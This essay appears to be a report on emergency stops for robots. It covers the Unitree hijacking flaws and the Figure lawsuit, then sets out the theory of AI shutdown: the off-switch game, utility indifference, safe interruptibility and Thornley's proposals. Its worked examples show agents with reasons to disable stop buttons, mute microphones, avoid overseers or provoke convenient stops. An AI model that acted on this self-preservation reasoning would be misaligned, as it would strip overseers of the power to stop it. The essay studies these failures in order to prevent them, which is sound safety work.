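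Alternatively, the safety processor could reject any update without the maker's digital signature, a mathematical proof that the update came from whoever holds a secret key. This would allow quick repairs and keep out intruders who do not have the key. It would not protect against the maker or a thief who has stolen the key, so it would lack much of the protection Musk promised. A small circuit that nobody can update is worth the occasional recall for the last connection to the motors, but for everything above it, the ability to repair mistakes is probably more valuable.

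### The Unitree vulnerabilities

In September 2025, two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a serious flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the flaw affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot's computer, and the hijacked robot could then infect others nearby automatically.

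The attack did not have to come through the internet, so a chip that blocked only internet updates might not have blocked it. The attacker could also have overridden a stop that ran as a program on the hijacked computer, regardless of what memory held the original instructions, but not a button wired separately to the motor drives.

The case also weakens the argument for relying on patches, since they help only if they can still be installed. According to Red Hot Cyber, Makris warned that an attacker could keep owners from updating a hijacked robot, which would leave it permanently vulnerable.

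The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company reportedly stopped answering in July. The researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company also said its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only with the user's permission, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw Update Imminent*. This default helps against remote attacks but does little against someone nearby with a Bluetooth device.

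In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the smaller humanoid. One attack could start over Bluetooth and reach the computer that controls the robot's walking, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). When that report was published, no software version had been confirmed to fix either flaw, but Laflamme said Unitree had patched the check that links a robot to its owner's cloud account. A stop button operated by phone would depend on that kind of check.

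If an intruder took over the walking computer, the separate safety processor could still cut the power when its timer ran out, but it could not make that computer lower the robot first. The person at the button would have to choose between a robot under someone else's control and one that might fall on them. Cutting the power is usually the better choice, especially for a bystander who can step back.

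### The emergency stop in the Figure lawsuit

A company can also decide not to finish the stop system. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, has accused the company of roughly that. He filed his complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

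Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. He then pushed for an emergency stop to protect staff who worked near the robots. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the complaint says Figure cooperated at first and then largely abandoned the work. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog summary of the complaint, adds that Figure allegedly dropped a certification of the emergency stop and let employees stand near robots without reliable stop controls. Gruendel also says the company removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

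Gruendel was concerned about the stop partly because of how hard the robot could hit. In tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 allegedly produced forces more than 20 times the threshold of pain. By his calculations, that was over twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure has since replaced this model with the Figure 03, so the allegations may not apply to its current robots.

Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, he received a raise of $10,000 a year and written praise in July, then Figure dismissed him on 2 September, citing a change in business direction. If the documents support that account, poor performance becomes a less convincing explanation, but they would not prove that Figure had abandoned the emergency stop.

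The trial may not settle that question either. Gruendel is suing over his dismissal, and one of the California laws he relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary. He could therefore win without proving that the robots were unsafe. Another presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut that presumption.

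No ruling or settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026. *Leader spotlight* (2026), Modern Robotics & A.I.'s profile of Figure chief executive Brett Adcock, still included the lawsuit on 6 December.

Whatever the court decides, the allegations describe a gap in Musk's proposal. Unchangeable memory can keep a company from weakening a stop after selling the robot, but it can't make the company install a good one, so outside certification matters. According to DDG, Gruendel's written recommendations included keeping a certified emergency stop.

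### A robot that comes with instructions for disabling it

The Californian start-up Satyress has gone furthest in telling the public how to stop its robot. The robot, ThreeHalves, attracted wide attention in July 2026. It has a humanoid upper body on four legs and can carry chainsaws and other tools, and Satyress intends it for wildfires, disaster zones and toxic industrial sites. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* explains that a person operates it remotely. Its main dangers are therefore faults, hijackings and harmful orders.

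The operator can halt ThreeHalves by raising a palm. If the electronics fail, an air-powered brake locks the robot, according to Electronics For You. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that Satyress's website also describes pin locks and shared air tanks that a bystander could pierce to stop the robot. Lorry parking brakes work on a similar principle, with air pressure holding the brake open against a spring, so a leak lets the spring close it. If Satyress uses the same arrangement, no software update could keep a punctured tank from stopping the robot. Its four legs also make it less likely than a humanoid to topple when its joints lock.

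Piercing a tank is a poor way to stop a robot in everyday use. A bystander needs a suitable tool or a gun and has to hit the right place, and a damaged pressure tank can be dangerous. Knowing where to pierce the tank would also help someone who wanted to sabotage a rescue. Its advantage as a last resort is that, unlike Musk's four triggers, it requires no working electronics.

Satyress also advertises the robot's physical limits. A standard American doorway would slow it considerably, it can't turn around in some narrow hallways, and larger horns would keep it from passing through pedestrian doors. These are mechanical safeguards, like the limits on speed and strength that Musk described in 2021, but designers can't rely on them in a household robot, which has to fit through doors.

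Mugglehead reported that Satyress was still testing components of ThreeHalves, that the robot's legs did not fully work, and that a commercial version was more than two years away. Some people online have suggested that the whole project is art, and The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top* described its publicity images as so odd that they almost looked like parody. The brakes may not work as described, but makers of more conventional robots could still publish this kind of information. Tesla, for example, could tell buyers where the Optimus stop button is, whether its signal passes through the main computer, and what the robot does in the seconds after someone presses it.

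## The off-switch game: when a robot gains by letting a person stop it

Even a separate stop circuit can't keep a robot from covering its stop button or staying out of reach. A robot that plans ahead might do either if its plan would work better without interruption.

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented this argument at a conference in March 2008. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes several drives that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including self-protection and the gathering of resources. A drive here is a tendency, rather than an instinct or a feeling, that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. It can't play any more games once someone has turned it off, so by its own scoring, letting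 that happen is a very bad choice.

In 2016, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He wrote that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The robot would have this incentive even without malice or a programmed wish to survive.

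Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will press the stop button on the way. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.95 points. If it disables the button, which takes a little time and lowers its score by 0.01 points, it can expect 0.99. The robot does better by disabling the button because its score doesn't depend on why someone might have wanted to press it.

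The argument rests on five premises:

- The machine plans ahead, comparing actions by how well they are likely to serve some goal.
- Its model of the world includes the button and what happens after someone presses it.
- It can do something that makes a press less likely or less effective.
- Staying on serves the goal better than stopping.
- Resisting costs less than it gains, and nothing else the machine values outweighs the difference.

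Each of these can fail. The second fails for an ordinary chess program, whose calculations cover only the board and not its power cable. It probably also fails for software that only turns camera images into arm movements. It is more likely to hold for a language model that plans a humanoid's day, because its training text includes long discussions of off switches.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the fourth premise fails if the task is complete or another machine can take over. It also notes that even a system that does better by continuing won't resist shutdown unless it has learned to act on that advantage and is able to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the core of the argument, that an early shutdown lowers the chance of reaching a goal that takes time. But it concedes that this shows only that the system has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that it will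 try to.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to satisfy the first premise because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. A system able to improve itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and would end up acting as if it maximised a single score. This argument is about where self-improvement leads, so it may not describe systems sold today. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts this model of AI for the sake of argument, but acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to it.

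### The game and its solution

The coffee robot resists because it treats its goal as certain. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth researcher asked what would change if a robot tried to do what a person wanted without being sure what that was.

In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. A positive *U* means that the person is better off if the robot goes ahead, and a negative one means that the person is worse off. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate of how likely each value is. It has three choices:

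1. **Act.** The robot goes around the button, for example by disabling it, and carries out the action. The result is *U*.
2. **Switch itself off.** Nothing happens, and the result is 0.
3. **Wait.** The robot announces what it plans to do and leaves the button working. The person either lets it go ahead, for a result of *U*, or stops it, for a result of 0.

The robot picks the choice with the highest expected value, which is the average result weighted by how likely each outcome is. Acting is worth E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the expected value of whichever is larger, *U* or 0.

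Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So waiting is never worse than the better of the two alternatives, and it is better than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose a household robot proposes to throw out a pile of papers on the kitchen table. The papers have a 90 percent chance of being rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the owner, and a 10 percent chance of including something important, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting for the owner is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the owner stops the robot in the bad case. The robot therefore gains 2 points by leaving the button alone, even though it is 90 percent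 sure the papers are rubbish.

The robot gains from what the person knows. If the button went off at random, it would be equally likely to interrupt good and bad actions. Waiting would then be worth some fraction of E[*U*], which is never more than the robot would get from the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the robot must treat a press as evidence that its estimate was wrong. A robot that treats the person as an obstacle is in the same position as the coffee robot.

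### When the person makes mistakes

People also press buttons by accident, panic, or fail to notice a danger. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 30 percent of the time, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. Acting is still worth 7, so the robot does better by bypassing the button. Most of the loss comes from the owner stopping the robot when the papers are rubbish.

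A robot that is less sure does better by letting the same owner decide. If its action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20, acting is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the owner, who judges correctly 70 percent of the time, is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8, so it is the best choice.

There is a simple rule for how many mistakes the robot will tolerate. Let *G* be the expected gain from the good cases (0.9 × 10 = 9 in the first example) and *L* the expected loss from the bad ones (0.1 × 20 = 2). If the person errs equally often in both directions, waiting stays the best choice as long as the error rate is below

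min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait, no errors | Wait, 30% errors | Highest error rate at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 5.7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 6.87 | 2% |

The bottom row shows a problem for any robot that learns. As it watches its owner throw out one pile of papers after another, it may become 99 percent sure, at which point an owner who errs one time in thirty is no longer reliable enough. At complete certainty, the limit on the owner's error rate is zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that a robot dealing with a fallible person must have some uncertainty to leave the switch alone.

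A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a quite reliable estimate of what it should do, the toddler does not, and showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But the game has no separate category for toddlers, so a robot that overestimates how often adults make mistakes would treat an adult the same way.

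A flat error rate doesn't reflect that most people take more care when more is at stake, so the researchers also model a person who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. In the 90 percent example with β = 5, the owner would wrongly keep rubbish 12 percent of the time but let the robot discard something important only 2 percent of the time. Waiting would be worth about 7.9, so the robot would wait. With β = 10, those error rates rise to 27 and 12 percent and the value of waiting drops to about 6.3, so the robot would act.

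Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it a stronger incentive to wait but makes it less useful to its owner. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to let a person it considers irrational switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done.

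The game also assumes that waiting does no harm, though in a kitchen it may do a lot, for example when a glass is already falling off the table. In the 99 percent row, if waiting loses more than 0.2 points, acting is the better choice, even if the person never errs. The person is also the robot's only source of information about *U* in the game. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

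### Listening without obeying

Neth objects that even a tiny chance of a misunderstanding can be enough to make a robot act without asking. In the example, an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for a person called Alice. Rob considers every value between −10 and +90 equally likely, so there is a 90 percent chance that Alice would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5, which is only 0.5 more.

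Now suppose Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, because Rob mishears it or because Alice is lying or doesn't know what she wants. If the error rate is above about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking. This matches the rule above, since the expected gain is 40.5, the expected loss is 0.5, and 0.5 / (40.5 + 0.5) is about 1.2 percent. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring.

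Neth then separates learning what Alice says from deferring to her, which the original paper had treated as closely related. Learning what Alice says can't hurt Rob on average, as long as Rob remains free to decide afterwards. Deferring means doing what she says. At an error rate of 2 percent, a "no" from Alice would leave Rob about 84 percent sure that she doesn't want the hotel. Rob would still book it, because a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5. Even after the refusal, booking is worth about +2.8.

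A stop button wired directly to the motors has an advantage over a spoken command that passes through the robot's planner, because the robot can't ignore it and carry on. But this helps only after someone has pressed the button, and a robot that expects a mistaken stop has an incentive to interfere before then.

A robot might also have reasons not to value information. The game assumes that the robot maximises average results and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that exact revision takes too much computation for any large problem. A robot that allows for the possibility of making mistakes in revising its beliefs can sometimes do better by avoiding new information. The same is true of a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, a trait many buyers might otherwise want.

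One could object that a robot shouldn't defer to people who are probably wrong, and Neth agrees if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the robot's uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If it obeys only when its initial beliefs about those preferences are sensible, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

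### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. A humanoid with cameras facing in several directions may see things that its owner can't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that a robot may then do better if it doesn't always wait for the person, even if the person reasons perfectly and both want the same result.

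Their example is an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
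| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average result is −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. Overall, always waiting is worth 1 point.

The assistant can do better by running old code without asking and waiting only when it has new code. Old code is worth +1 on average. With new code, the person refuses version 1.0, for a value of 0, and accepts version 2.0, for +5, which averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. The person is better off by the agreed measure, even though the assistant bypasses them half the time.

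Letting the assistant say which code it has would solve this particular problem. The person would run only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is among the best strategies if the person knows everything the robot knows, or if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, so this part of the original result still holds.

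Partial fixes can backfire, however. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the full number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking and wait only with the other. A person who knows this strategy can infer from the assistant's waiting which type it has, and the full version number lets them use that information. The researchers also found cases in which letting the robot send slightly more detailed messages made it wait less.

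Garber and colleagues say a person might object to a robot that bypasses the button for that person's benefit, because the model's score may leave out things the person cares about. Someone might prefer a robot that always asks, even if it manages files less well. The model also covers only a single decision, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often their examples resemble real situations.

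### When the robot's picture of human values is wrong

In all these games, the robot's estimate is uncertain but basically sound, so evidence can correct it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot with a programming error in the formula it uses to interpret evidence. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a framework in which a machine works out a person's goals from what the person does.

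In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 point. A risky one is worth +2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. The robot works properly nine times in ten. One time in ten, its formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates the risky action's value as +54 when the true value is −50.

The faulty robot compares 1 point for the safe action with either 2 or 54 for the risky one. Because the risky action scores higher in both possibilities it considers, an order to stop could never seem right, and the robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The robot is uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but about the wrong thing. The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and loses 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points that the best possible outcome would bring.

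Carey then builds in a stop that the robot has to obey. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway. This yields 1 point with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a route avoids the place where the stop works, the faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again. A humanoid might avoid the stop simply by working in a room where nobody can reach the button.

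This is a serious problem for using uncertainty as a safety measure, because a stop button is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake. Carey concludes that the stop should depend on one small module that engineers can check thoroughly, not on all of the robot's beliefs and goals being correct. The robot should also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a small incentive to keep it. A separate safety processor with fixed code could provide the module, but the robot's incentives depend on its goals. Researchers have tried to design goals that make the robot indifferent to being shut down.

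### Does the argument predict resistance?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theory gives much reason to expect dangerous resistance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he examines whether the theory supports the claim that people would struggle to shut down an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

One objection is that a reason to stay on for the sake of one goal may not hold once everything a machine values is counted. Staying on may help a robot fetch coffee, but if it also gives weight to human wishes, it has a reason to obey a stop command, and whether it resists depends on which reason is stronger. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would ruin many goals, so a machine would need unusual values to prefer causing one to shutting down.

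Both points are sound, and Omohundro already allows for the first by defining a drive as a tendency that is present unless designers counteract it. Designers therefore have to make respect for a stop outweigh the task in every situation where someone might press the button. The second point matters less for a household robot, because a robot that blocks its stop button while crushing someone's hand is dangerous even though the ruin of civilisation plays no part in its calculation.

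Thorstad also disputes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of their own shutdown button. If the button is pressed with probability *p*, the agent can expect *p* times the value of being off plus (1 − *p*) times the value of staying on. The agent therefore always gains by lowering *p* when staying on is worth more, and by raising *p* when being off is worth more. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

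Thorstad thinks this overlooks the effect of being asked to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but it also prefers to drop them when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. If people urgently want to shut a machine down, it should also take that as evidence that continuing would end badly.

Neth and Carey give the best reply. In their examples, a 1.2 percent chance of a misleading answer, or one wrong sign, is enough for a request to lose its force. Thorstad cites Neth's paper as a challenge to this reasoning but does not work through it. Thorstad's case is stronger than Neth's hotel example suggests, because the worst outcome there was an unwelcome booking. Suppose an action has a 99 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −1,000. The expected gain is 9.9 and the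 expected loss is 10, so waiting is the best choice unless the person is wrong almost half the time. A robot that recognises a possible disaster therefore has good reason to listen even to an unreliable person. Carey's faulty robot does not recognise it, so the disagreement is about whether a machine can be capable enough to resist a stop and still be badly wrong about what people value.

A related theorem addresses this by counting goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that after training, a system is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training, however those goals rank situations it has never met. In a suitable new situation, most of those sets favour staying on. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work this way, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*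 (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave.

Thorstad is probably right about the counting. Trained models do apply what they learn to new situations, so the assumption that they learn nothing about unfamiliar cases is hard to defend. But a robot trained to clear tables might have learned either to stop when people object or to finish the job despite interruptions. Both could earn the highest score in training if nobody pressed the button.

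## Attempts to make a machine indifferent to its stop button

If someone says "stop" to a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil, the robot should put the pan down on the nearest safe surface and then switch itself off. It should also have done nothing beforehand to avoid or provoke the order. Since about 2010, researchers have looked for goals and training methods that would make a capable machine behave this way even if its designers got the rest of its goals wrong.

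Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of trouble. A very capable AI could prevent this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing its reason for doing so by making it indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

### Paying the robot for stopping

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve people's ability to correct it. For the narrower case of a stop button, they list five requirements:

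1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other machines, or changes itself, only in ways that keep the stop working.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of penalising the machine for blocking the button. The machine would still gain from staying on, so it would have reason to look for ways to block the button that the penalty didn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

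Their alternative starts with two scores, *U*ₙ for the normal task and *U*ₛ for shutting down properly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delivering the pan is worth 10 points and putting it down safely after a stop order is worth 2. If the robot switches scores when it hears "stop", the order lowers its total by 8 points, so it has a reason to mute its microphone. If designers raise the score for stopping to 20, the robot gains 10 points from the order and might tilt the pan to frighten someone into giving it. Setting both scores to 10 would work only until the number of points the robot could expect from its task changed.

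Utility indifference keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction whenever someone stops the robot:

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody says "stop", and *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no stop; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | stop; *a*].

Here *a* is what the robot did before the order. The first term is the number of points the robot could have expected without the order, and the second subtracts the number it can expect from shutting down. In the example, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8, so a robot that stops gets 2 + 8 = 10 points, the same as one that finishes the delivery.

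After the order, the correction is a fixed sum that the robot can no longer change. If dropping the pan scores −50 on the shutdown scale, the totals with the correction are 10 for putting it down and −42 for dropping it, so the robot puts it down. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine will not accept even the smallest loss on its normal task to change the chance that the button is pressed.

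### Why an indifferent robot is careless with the pan

The same proof shows what is wrong with the design. Until someone says "stop", the robot behaves exactly as if nobody ever will.

Suppose the robot can carry the pan slowly along the worktop, where it can always put the pan down, or quickly across the open floor with one hand. The quick route saves a few seconds, worth 0.1 points, but a stop on that route would spill the oil, which scores −100 on the shutdown scale. The correction for the quick route is then 10.1 + 100 = 110.1, which raises the score for being stopped there from −100 to 10.1. The robot therefore expects 10.1 points on the quick route and 10 on the slow one, whether or not anyone stops it, so it takes the quick one. If ordered to stop, it will obey and spill the oil, which may burn somebody.

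Soares and colleagues describe a machine that writes the software for heavy construction equipment and would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make that equipment respond to a stop command. A household robot of this kind would likewise have no reason to spend a minute reporting a broken microphone, or to make sure that a kitchen trolley it had programmed also stopped. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference does work. However, these include people staying alert and keeping the ability to shut down the machine and any helpers it creates, which are largely the things a designer would want the robot to protect.

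The correction can also reward a robot for getting itself stopped at convenient moments. Suppose half of its trips succeed and score 10 points, while the other half end with oil on the floor and score 0, for an average of 5. If the robot arranges for someone to stop it whenever oil starts to spill, every trip without a stop is a success. The expected score without a stop rises to 10, and the correction gives the robot the same score for the trips that people interrupt. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Getting someone to stop a spill may be helpful, but the robot also gains from keeping people away from the button when a trip is going well.

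Carey also considers a cruder way to calculate the compensation, which gives the robot whatever reward it expects at the moment it reaches the button. That robot may still get more reward by taking a route that avoids the button.

Later designs try to fix some of these problems. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that the 2015 designs fail the fourth requirement and proposes another scoring rule. However, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) notes that agents using this rule still act as if they were certain nobody would shut them down. They would start long projects they had almost no chance of finishing, such as heating oil for dinner just before the owner switches them off for the night.

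The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a machine plan as if it could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, but then accept the request when it comes. If refusing seems to carry no penalty, the machine gains nothing by preventing the request. The method can modify any goal, whereas the off-switch game needs a robot already trying to serve the person. The method meets all the 2015 requirements except the one about new machines, for which it needs an extension. A robot that plans as if it could refuse would probably still choose the quick route with the pan, unless its designers also scored it on being ready to stop.

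### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error could also learn to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and uses the rewards that follow to adjust its estimates of how good those actions are. If people often interrupt a robot during training, it might learn to avoid them.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains their definition, a learner is safely interruptible if it learns from interrupted training how to get the most reward in a world without further interruptions. Whether it does depends on a detail of the learning rule. After each step, two common rules move the estimate for the last action towards these targets:

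- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the estimated value of the *best* action available next
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × the estimated value of the action that *actually* comes next

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number that sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying the pan through the kitchen, past its owner, or 8 for taking a longer route through an empty hall. The owner stops it on half of its trips through the kitchen, and it earns nothing on those trips. Ignoring γ, Sarsa averages the rewards the robot received and values the kitchen route at 5, so the robot learns to take the hall, where nobody can stop it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available halfway across the kitchen, which is still to carry on, for 10 points. It therefore values the kitchen route at 10, and the robot keeps walking past its owner.

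Q-learning needs enough uninterrupted trips to find out how they end. The interruption also has to override an action the robot could otherwise have taken. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple tests from the AI company DeepMind, includes one in which a program has to cross a small grid where an interruption may freeze it. The program can detour to a button that disables the interruption, but a safe program would ignore the button. The scoring for this test is only approximate, according to the paper, and can break down if the program happens to know in advance whether an interruption will occur.

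Its list of methods that are not safely interruptible without modification also includes policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely a program is to take each action. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models. Engineers would have to check the exact rule they use, though, because a method's name is not a reliable guide. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one generalisation of Sarsa eventually behaves like Q-learning.

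Safe interruptibility keeps a robot from learning during training to avoid its owner. It does not help with a planner that has read about off switches and infers that a stop would end the task. Q-learning also ignores what follows a forced stop, so, as with utility indifference, the robot does not learn to carry the pan of oil in a way that makes stopping safe.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

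Thornley approached the problem by asking which assumptions make resistance likely. *The shutdown problem* divides the argument described earlier into three theorems:

- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
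- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence a later press, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Even if the robot with the pan is exactly balanced between finishing and stopping, one more dish to fry could tip it towards finishing.

The balance is fragile because the theorems largely rule out what economists call incomplete preferences. Thornley illustrates these with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and still choose at random if the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

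Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until someone shuts the machine down. Such a machine always picks the better of two runs of equal length, but it picks at random between a short run and a long one, however much better one of them is.

Thornley argues that the robot would not choose at random whether to resist when someone tried to stop it, because outside a laboratory no action guarantees a run of a particular length. Allowing a stop and resisting it both leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. The table applies the numbers from one of Thornley's examples to a robot that can mute its microphone, which takes time and lowers its score by one point.

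| | Short run | Long run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the microphone on** | 1 point (90% likely) | 3 points (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| **Mute it** | 0 points (10% likely) | 2 points (90% likely) | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises its average score mutes the microphone. Thornley's robot ignores how likely each length is and compares the options within each column. Leaving the microphone on is better in both columns, so the robot never gives up any of its score to delay a stop. This holds even if the robot has a bad goal, such as moving as many pans as possible regardless of who gets burned.

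Under some further conditions, the robot adds up how well each option does at each length and picks the option with the highest total. Thornley compares this to how people might live if they were certain they couldn't change their chance of dying at any given moment. They would still save for the future, just as the robot would still wait for the oil to cool.

These agents might also be reckless, as Thornley acknowledges. In another example, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Stealing makes a shutdown 99 percent likely, and a shutdown would cost the agent a further $100. It steals anyway, because stealing leaves it a dollar ahead whether or not it is shut down. A kitchen robot could run with the pan of hot oil for the same reason, even though running would make someone shout "stop". Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to score theft lower. That is a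 reasonable answer when the first mistake does little harm, but a robot carrying hot oil could put someone in hospital before anyone retrains it.

The robot could also block a stop by accident, for example by putting the pan on the remote control. Thornley recommends several independent ways to shut the machine down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. But he defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a robot will still avoid getting hit by a car. By that definition, pulling out the battery might count as an accident, and the robot could have a reason to resist it.

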